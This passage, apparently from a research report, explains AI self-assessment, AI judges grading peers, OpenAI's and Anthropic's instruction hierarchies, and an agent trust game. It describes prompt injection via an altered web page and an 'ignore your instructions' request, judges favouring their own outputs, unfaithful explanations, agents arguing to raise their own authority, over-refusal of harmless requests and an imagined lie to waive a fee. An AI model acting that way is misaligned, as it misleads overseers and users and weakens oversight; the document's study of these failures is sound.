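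A model with this record is much more informative when it reports an injection than when it doesn't. Suppose it has a 50% chance of receiving an injection, notices 20% of injections, and never raises a false alarm. If it says it detects nothing, the chance that there was no injection rises only from 50% to about 56%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even the successes show introspection. A model could report an injected thought just because something about the trial was unusual. To test this, they added trials that left the activations unchanged but opened with an instruction telling the model it was obsessed with some topic. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Lindsey's Claude models, so they used models anyone can download.

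Two of these, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, could often tell injection trials from ordinary ones, as Claude had. But they also often reported an injected thought when the researchers had only changed the prompt. Even when they could choose between a changed prompt, an injected thought and neither, they couldn't reliably tell a changed prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection isn't enough to prove introspection, but they don't conclude that the models are incapable of it. Their results may not hold for Claude.

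*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable. That seems a fair reading of the experiments so far.

### Comparing itself with an instructor

GPT-5.2 Codex estimated, on average, that its finished patches had a 73% chance of success, but its actual success rate was 35%. Suppose a judge running this model relies on such an estimate to choose between its own plan for a software repair and that of an instructor who has succeeded on half of comparable tasks. It will prefer its own plan. Over 100 such tasks, it would complete about 35 repairs, compared with about 50 if it followed the instructor.

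The judge could avoid this mistake if someone gave it its past results, scored against an answer key. It would then expect to succeed about a third of the time and would defer to the instructor, but this correction wouldn't come from self-knowledge. The judge's confidence is also only slightly better than guessing (AUROC 0.58) at identifying the exceptions, which are the repairs it should handle itself.

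A hospital manager who wants to know how reliable an ordering agent is therefore loses little by ignoring the agent's own estimate of its reliability. The agent's record is better evidence, and where there is no record, another model that reads the same question may predict the agent's success about as well as the agent can. The agent's estimate is probably most useful on questions of fact, where it may have information that other models lack about whether it remembers the answer.

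A model's self-knowledge is even harder to establish when the question is whose aims are better. The tests of confidence and error-finding have answer keys, and Lindsey knew which word the researchers had injected. Nobody has a comparable record of a model's aims, and models can be wrong about why they did something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option came first in every multiple-choice example given to the models. The models began to favour the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons. A judge's explanation that it chose its own plan for the patients' sake may be mistaken in the same way, without any intention to deceive.

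## How AI systems rate one another when no answer key exists

A hospital that wants to compare several AI agents may have no answer key. An easy substitute is to use one agent's answers as the key and grade the others against them. An agent does much the same when it trusts an instructor because the two usually agree.

### Marking a peer against one's own answers

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and scores each peer by how often the peer's answer matches its own. A copy that answers identically scores 100%. A peer that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the judge's, agrees with the judge when both are right (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76) or both are wrong (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). It therefore scores 77%, far below the copy, even though it is more accurate.

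This kind of score rewards a peer for every wrong answer it shares with the judge and penalises it for every right answer that the judge got wrong:

score − true accuracy = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the peer is right)

The copy gains 20 points from shared mistakes and loses nothing. The 95% peer gains 1 point and loses 19.

If the peers' errors are all independent of the judge's, the judge at least ranks them in the right order. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the order is reversed on yes-or-no questions when every peer correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some that it gets wrong. The table shows both cases for the judge that is right 80% of the time.

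| Peer's true accuracy | Score if its errors are independent of the judge's | Score if it is right whenever the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, a system that makes no mistakes ranks last. Real models fall between the two columns. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Although Llama-3 70B answers 79% of that exam correctly, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

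### What three judges can learn from agreement

With three judges, an observer can measure how often each pair agrees and, under certain conditions, use the three agreement rates to calculate each judge's accuracy without knowing any of the answers. The calculation assumes that half the true answers are "yes" and that each judge is equally accurate whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, so one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge's mistake more likely.

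For each judge, let b = 2 × accuracy − 1. A judge that guesses has a b of 0, one that is always right has 1, and one that is always wrong has −1. For any two judges,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = b₁ × b₂

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the values of b are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The observer doesn't know this, but sees that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The formula turns these rates into the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The observer can then isolate the first judge:

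b₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

So b₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first judge's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.9, the other two judges' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7, and if it is 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0.3. Both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement rates, so we need outside knowledge to tell whether the judges are usually right or usually wrong. A judge's confidence in its own accuracy is not enough, since many models overestimate how accurate they are.

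This kind of estimate goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody has the true answer. Their method handles questions with more than two possible answers, and it works by repetition:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by taking the majority's view.
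2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Work out again how likely each answer is, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

This can do better than a simple vote, because a reliable minority may outweigh an unreliable majority. But its basic form still assumes that the judges make mistakes independently.

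Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies with an accuracy of 0.6, and judge 3 is independent with an accuracy of 0.9. The copies agree on every question, which gives a product of 1. Each agrees with judge 3 on 58% of the questions, which gives a product of 0.16. The calculation then gives b₁² = (1 × 0.16) ÷ 0.16 = 1. The method therefore rates the copies as perfectly accurate and gives judge 3, the most accurate of the three, an accuracy of only 0.58.

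A fourth judge can reveal that some judges share mistakes. Suppose it is independent and has an accuracy of 0.8. Its product with judge 3 is 0.48, and its product with each copy is 0.12. If all errors were independent, the observer could split the four judges into two pairs, multiply the pairs' products, and get the same result for every split. But pairing the copies with each other gives 1 × 0.48 = 0.48, while pairing each copy with one of the other judges gives 0.16 × 0.12, or about 0.02. The results differ, so the errors can't all be independent.

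The figures don't show which judges share mistakes, though. The copies do, but the figures fit equally well with the copies always being right and judges 3 and 4 sharing mistakes. Any set of answers from a group is consistent with one member always being right and the others being wrong wherever they differ from it.

### Rewarding honest answers

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that judges report what they believe. If a judge gains by saying whatever it expects the others to say, agreement is even weaker evidence that the judges are right. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, tries to remove that incentive by paying each judge according to how well its report predicts another judge's report. The designer sets the payments so that a judge who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. For language models, a developer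 could replace the payment with a reward in training.

A later scheme by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh scores two judges by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions match. Two honest judges with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 agree on 62% of shared questions and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 0.12. If both say "yes" to everything, both rates are 100% and they score zero.

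Peer prediction gives judges a reason to be honest and make an effort, but no new information about who is right. Two copies of the same judge that share every mistake would score 0.5, the maximum under this scheme. So would two judges that ignored the questions and answered "yes" for the longer half of the texts.

### Whether models favour their own work

A copy's approval is weaker evidence if self-preference leads it to favour the judge's work over equally good work by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran an early test of this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without seeing who had written them.

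If two models applied the same standard, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 40% of the time. The actual totals were above 100%. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell too. They took this as evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but noted that the correlation doesn't prove it.

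A judge may also choose its own answer because that answer really is better. Researchers can rule this out by looking only at cases where the judge's answer was worse than its rival's. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a further problem. If a question was too hard for the judge to answer, it may also be too hard for the judge to mark, so the judge may pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. They tested for this in four steps:

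1. Find questions on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's.
2. Measure how strongly the judge favours its own answer anyway.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also wrong or worse than the rival's, and measure again.
4. Count only the difference as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original method would have reported remained. The results varied widely between models and tasks.

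| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's equally bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | −23 points |

The last row comes from a partial repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 showed the reverse of self-preference, as it was more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than its own. But GPT-5, another language model, identified the inferior summaries, so this isn't a comparison with ground truth. On MMLU, which has an answer key, 7 of the 11 models still showed significant self-preference.

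### Newer tests of self-preference

Other researchers control for quality by comparing how different judges rate the same answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of related models, each from one developer (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each judge rated answers from its own family and the others, but never its own output. Each comparison divided one point between two answers. Qwen's answers averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other judges. Yi's answers were weaker, averaging 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both judges gave their own family 0.076 more than the other judges did.

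A simpler measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. It would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Across all four families, the corrected advantage was 6.7 points, and it remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human opinions on which answer was better.

Much of this advantage seems to be linked to familiarity. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the effect, since predictable text may differ from other text in other ways.

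More recent models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practising American doctors to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight showed this bias. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

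In a third experiment, described in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 useful story ingredients from a list of 200 rather than write anything. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7. All the selections drew on the same ready-made sentences, so no judge could respond to a familiar style. Each model still had recognisable tastes, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

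Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average, mostly because some models chose better and some judges were more generous. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both factors and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average difference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

Labels had a much clearer effect. Judges gave an average score of about 4.9 to selections that the prompt described as their own, and about 4.5 to those it described as another language model's. Whether the label was true made almost no difference, and all ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as their own.

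Self-preference almost disappears in some experiments but is strong in others, partly because researchers measure it differently. Ansari and colleagues count any case in which a judge rates its own answer higher than other judges do. This can include cases where the judge doesn't recognise its own work. For example, a model that recommends a certain drug as the best treatment will also give high marks to answers that recommend it. Roytburg and colleagues test whether the judge favours its own bad answer over another model's, which excludes most genuine mistakes.

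An AI judge may favor a copy of itself because of the copy's style or because the two share beliefs. The reason makes little difference to someone who has to rely on the judge, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding names can't help with shared beliefs.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Even a judge that treats every author fairly will approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems make together more often than independent systems would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for them in multiple-choice exams. Two models that both get a question wrong may choose different wrong answers. If a question has three wrong options and each model picked one of them at random, the two would match a third of the time.

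In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more of these mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

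Two models can make the same mistake without shared training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The effect on an AI judge is the same either way. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions that they had got right and it had got wrong.

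Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that think as they do. This requires a measure of similarity that doesn't count two models as alike just because both are good. A simple version is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The measure Goel and colleagues used also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option.

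Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). This was partly justified, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on a multiple-choice version with an answer key (41% versus 51%).

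Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks. Their study and Kim and colleagues' date from the first half of 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. If the trend has continued, a second opinion from another company's model is less useful than it used to be.

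### How many known answers a judge can save

A judge's bias is much less harmful if people can measure it. Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 of an agent's answers and passes 85% of them. Doctors check another 200, chosen at random, and pass 80%. The judge marks those 200 as well and passes 86%, which is 6 points too many. Subtracting 6 points from 85% gives an estimate of 79% for the agent's accuracy. In general,

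estimate = judge's score on the large set + (doctors' score − judge's score) on the answers that both marked

This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. But a poor judge makes the correction uncertain, so the hospital may not save much of the doctors' time. Dorner and colleagues showed that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each doctor's check is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) checks without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. No other unbiased way of combining the same two samples does better.

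They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the agent is. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the known answers, so the 200 checks in this example would be as useful as no more than 400.

This is because a good agent rarely makes mistakes. A judge that is no more accurate than the agent will mismark at least as many answers as the agent gets wrong. The table shows three judges marking 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. All three agree with the doctors on 90% of the answers, but some help more than others.

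| What the judge marks as wrong | What 100 doctors' checks are worth |
|---|---|
| All 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 180 checks |
| 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones | About 125 checks |
| Nothing | 100 checks |

A high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge can save much work or rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can, without further assumptions, be wrong about a model's overall score by up to 10 points in either direction. It could then reverse the order of two models whose true scores are almost 20 points apart.

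In the paper's experiments with real models, the gain from using a judge was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two mainly when one of the best models of the time graded a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models used.

The limit of two depends on the judge having no advantage over the agent. If marking a task is much easier than doing it, or if the judge has special training, the limit is higher. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the agent could multiply the value of the known answers by up to ten. But the limit of two applies when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, which is one of the cases where people most want help. It also applies to poorly instructed human markers.

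### Remedies

Using judges from several developers, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, reduces the influence of any one family's tastes. The choice of judges clearly matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families on a panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a balanced panel. But it doesn't make the judges independent. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, averaging n equally noisy judges reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

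n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. A hospital may therefore gain more from one unusual judge than from several popular ones, if the unusual judge is reasonably accurate. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for judging and never using it in the systems under test. It adds that this may not remove the bias, because different families learn from overlapping text.

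Hiding authorship is easy and worth doing, since Chae and colleagues found that a label alone moved scores by about 0.4 points. But judges in Ansari and colleagues' experiment favoured their own answers even with the names hidden, and revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The two results are compatible because the label "your own selection" is unambiguous, while a model that reads "Claude Opus 5" above an answer has to work out whether that is its own name. Hiding names also doesn't remove familiar wording or shared beliefs.

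The order of the answers also affects which one a judge picks. When Awuni and colleagues showed their judges the same two answers in both orders, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time. Random guessing would have produced at most 50%, so position must have influenced the choice. Showing every pair in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie cancels this effect, but it leaves more than half the pairs without a winner.

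An evaluator might use a formula to correct a known bias, such as deducting marks for length because AI judges often give long answers higher scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this correction helped on one set of tasks, where length had nothing to do with quality. But in a collection of machine-written summaries, people also gave the longer ones higher scores, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator needs some independent evidence of which answers are good.

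A small sample of questions with known answers provides that evidence, and a few questions can be enough to correct some errors. In the three-judge example, the first judge's accuracy was either 0.9 or 0.1. If it answers three of these questions correctly, the odds in favor of 0.9 rise by a factor of 729. The copies that the method rated as perfect were right only 60% of the time. Their chance of answering ten such questions correctly is about 0.6%, so a short test would almost certainly show that they aren't perfect.

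The same sample can show how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates to estimate an agent's accuracy instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it passes 72% of an agent's answers. The agent's accuracy is then (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. These rates may differ for another agent, particularly one that shares the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of judge and model against ground truth.

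A small sample is much less useful for close comparisons. With 200 known answers, a measured accuracy of 90% could easily be 4 points too high or too low, so the sample can't show which of two agents is better if they are only a point apart. The hospital would need thousands of known answers for that. Using an AI judge no better than the agents would at most halve that number.

People also disagree about the correct answers to some questions. When Awuni and colleagues had two language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, the researchers agreed on only 266. The hospital can ask a few staff members whether the forecasting agent's aims are acceptable and treat their verdicts as the answer key, but other staff might have given different verdicts.

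## Whose instructions AI agents follow in practice

Developers rank instructions by source because they have to tell a model whom to obey before anyone has measured every agent's fitness. Authority therefore depends on role, and an AI system can hold a role as easily as a person can, provided someone entitled to assign the role has done so.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It calls the ranking the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 2025, has six levels, from the highest to the lowest:

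| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, mostly prohibitions | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds | Root rules |
| Developer | Whoever builds a product on the model | Root and system |
| User | Whoever uses the product | All of the above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as tone | All of the above, even by implication |
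| No authority | The model's own messages, results from tools, quoted text | Counts as an instruction only if a higher level delegates authority to it |

The model first collects everything that might be an instruction and assigns each item the authority level of the message or Spec section that contains it. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one. If two instructions at the same level conflict, it follows the later one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may only give hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The developer ranks above the user, so the tutor should keep giving hints.

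A message's level depends on the label the application gives it, which the model can't change. Two models that reasoned like the Georges could each conclude that the other was the fittest instructor available, but their messages would keep the same labels. However, a label shows only which channel a message came through. Developers can even send the model messages it never wrote, labelled as its own.

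### Instructions from another AI agent

None of these levels is reserved for AI systems, so the rank of another agent's instruction depends on how it arrives. If the ordering agent queries the forecaster as a tool and receives the reply "cancel tomorrow's delivery", the reply has no authority, and the ordering agent should treat it as information about what the forecaster recommends. If the hospital's software passes the same words to the ordering agent as a user message, they rank as a user's instruction. The hospital manager could also delegate authority to the forecaster on antibiotic deliveries alone by telling the ordering agent to follow its instructions about them.

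An AI agent gets no special authority over another just because it is a copy of the same model. OpenAI tells its model not to let lower-level content, including the model's own earlier messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. If a model's own words have no authority over it, it's hard to see why a copy's words should.

The same rule covers arguments. A message from a lower level may contain a moral appeal, or a logical argument that the Spec, properly interpreted, requires the model to comply. The model should generally refuse to debate how higher-level instructions apply to what it is doing. This policy would have stopped the Georges early, since their whole case was an argument about what "human being" means in a rule that ranked above them both. But a model that follows it will also ignore another agent that has found a real mistake in the model's interpretation.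 People can still correct the mistake by changing the rules or the training.

OpenAI also limits how agents pass authority to other agents. An agent may not create other agents unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it. If it delegates work, it must make sure that its helpers, and their helpers, stay within the limits its user agreed to and obey any later request to stop. An ordering agent that may spend €1,000 therefore can't let a helper spend €5,000. The limits must include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms new limits.

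OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi compared it with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". A new instruction forbids the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, agents still may not go beyond the agreed limits, even when doing so would benefit the user. But the rules on controlling side effects moved from the root level to the user level, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), so users can now explicitly override them.

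In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Under it, Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, from operators who build products on Claude, and from users. An operator or user can be a person or an AI system, since what matters is their role in the conversation. When one Claude model directs copies of itself, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions.

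Two copies with identical judgement can therefore have different authority because somebody gave them different jobs. Anthropic adds two safeguards for groups of agents. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action. And if the agents around Claude drift towards something harmful, Claude should not go along with them, even if they are copies of itself.

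### When a model may refuse

A ranking by source can put an incompetent developer above a wise user. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI accepts this because, if it trained models to decide whom to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for all their users. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models would still need a ranking. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but it doesn't settle how to trade one value against another.

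This is a good reason not to let a model raise its own rank, or a peer's, on the grounds of superior reasoning. The system still depends on moral judgement, because OpenAI wrote the root rules and decided who ranks where. The model must also judge whether two instructions conflict, what the higher-ranking one was for, and whether a piece of text is an instruction or a quotation.

A model may refuse a legitimate instructor mainly when the instruction conflicts with a higher one. For example, a system message that announces a "safety testing mode" doesn't suspend the root rules. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. If an instruction looks mistaken or its origin is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow a page on their company's internal website, but somebody has altered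 the page to include instructions that would weaken the company's security. Although the user did delegate authority to that page, the model should check with the user before acting on those instructions.

In other cases the model should behave like a conscientious employee. It may politely object when an instruction seems to be against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It may not act on its own to enforce law or morality.

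The 2026 version gives models more discretion about how to carry out instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new text, quoted by thezvi, warns against taking instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a model expects a user to regret an angry email, it can suggest reconsidering, but it may not act as though the user had already decided against sending it. Clubic describes a user who tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, when the airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family and should admit that it failed.

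A new section also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement with a decision. Anthropic takes a similar position on shutdown but gives Claude more room to refuse instructions. Claude may decline even an instruction from Anthropic if it seems seriously unethical, as long as it declines openly and doesn't lie to its overseers or sabotage their work. According to thezvi, the broader difference is that OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic emphasises character.

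### Training a model to follow a ranking

A label reaches a language model as part of its input, so the model has to learn in training that the label matters. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an early method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They created two kinds of training examples:

- In some, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They trained the model to give the answer that the whole request called for.
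- In others, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one. They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one.

The trained model got better at ignoring conflicting instructions, including kinds absent from its training, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests. This side effect is predictable because following a conflicting instruction and refusing a harmless one both come from misjudging whether two instructions conflict.

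Training of this kind makes a model more likely to respect the ranking, but can't guarantee it the way a password check can. OpenAI concedes that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, if the lower-ranked message in every training conflict was also rude, a model might learn to ignore rude messages instead of low-ranked ones, and then wrongly follow a low-ranked message that was polite. OpenAI now uses different methods for different parts of the Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company is exploring new training methods and says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

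### How often models comply

OpenAI has published compliance figures for an earlier version of the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations that together covered every section of the Spec dealing with text. In one, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model should write one. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

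| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These rates cover the whole Spec, including honesty and style, not just the chain of command. Guo and Wolfe report that respect for the chain of command also improved over these generations, though they attribute part of the overall rise to changes in the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. The newest models in the test did no better than GPT-5 Thinking, but with 596 conversations, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance.

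GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the top scorer, so it may have favoured its own responses. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by giving the grader a short marking guide for each conversation, which they had checked against human-labelled responses. This should catch clear mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a small advantage for responses that interpret the Spec as the grader does.

The conversations are also simple, everyday exchanges, which leave out the cases that matter most here, where agents carry out long tasks or someone tries to trick the model. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their developers' specifications. It does mention one more relevant source, the system card (the report OpenAI published with GPT-5), which includes a test of whether the model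 respects the hierarchy of instructions.

### An experiment on trust between agents

Agents in a team have to decide for themselves how far to rely on a teammate's work, because a ranking only establishes whose instructions to follow. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how they decide by making them pay to check each other. The idea comes from experimental economics, where researchers often judge trust by what people will risk rather than what they say.

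In Chen's game, four agents called A, B, C and D try to escape from a room. The password has four parts, each the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the others, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. Everyone starts with four coins. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. If it gets the same answer, it adds its endorsement. If not, a rival answer appears beside the first.
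- It can volunteer a password. If the password is right, all the surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and the rest score nothing. A, B and C run the model under test. D follows a script, so Chen controls when it gives a wrong answer. The game never announces D's mistakes, so the others can only infer them from a rival answer or a volunteer's death.

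Suppose an agent still has four coins, is sure of the other three answers, and thinks D's answer has a probability q of being wrong. If it volunteers immediately, it expects to keep 4 × (1 − q) coins. If it checks first and then escapes, it keeps 3. By this rough estimate, checking is better only if q is above 25%, and the chance of dying in the extra round raises that threshold. So an agent that keeps checking a teammate with a long, clean record is probably wasting its coins.

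Models differ in how cautious they are to begin with, so a raw count of checks isn't a good measure of trust. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. Chen measured trust by how much less the model checked when it could remember that its teammates had been reliable. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

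| Model | No memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant drop. GPT-5.4-mini showed a small drop, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was significant.

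Most of the models checked more when D had made an early mistake. Chen uses this to answer the objection that they had simply learned that checking is expensive, arguing that a model that was only saving money would have cut its checks whatever D's record was. Sonnet is an exception, averaging 2.2 checks either way.

Another difficulty is that most of the checks weren't aimed at D. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks, or roughly 0.2 per game, went to D's puzzle. Nearly all of the fall from 2.8 to 0.4 must therefore have come from fewer checks of the puzzles held by copies of GPT-5.1. For Opus, a similar calculation suggests that about 70% of the fall came from checking copies less. The headline figures therefore reflect models learning to rely on a team made up mostly of copies, at least as much as they reflect trust in one outsider. Relying on the team was reasonable, since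 easy arithmetic leaves little room for shared mistakes.

### How the models reacted to mistakes

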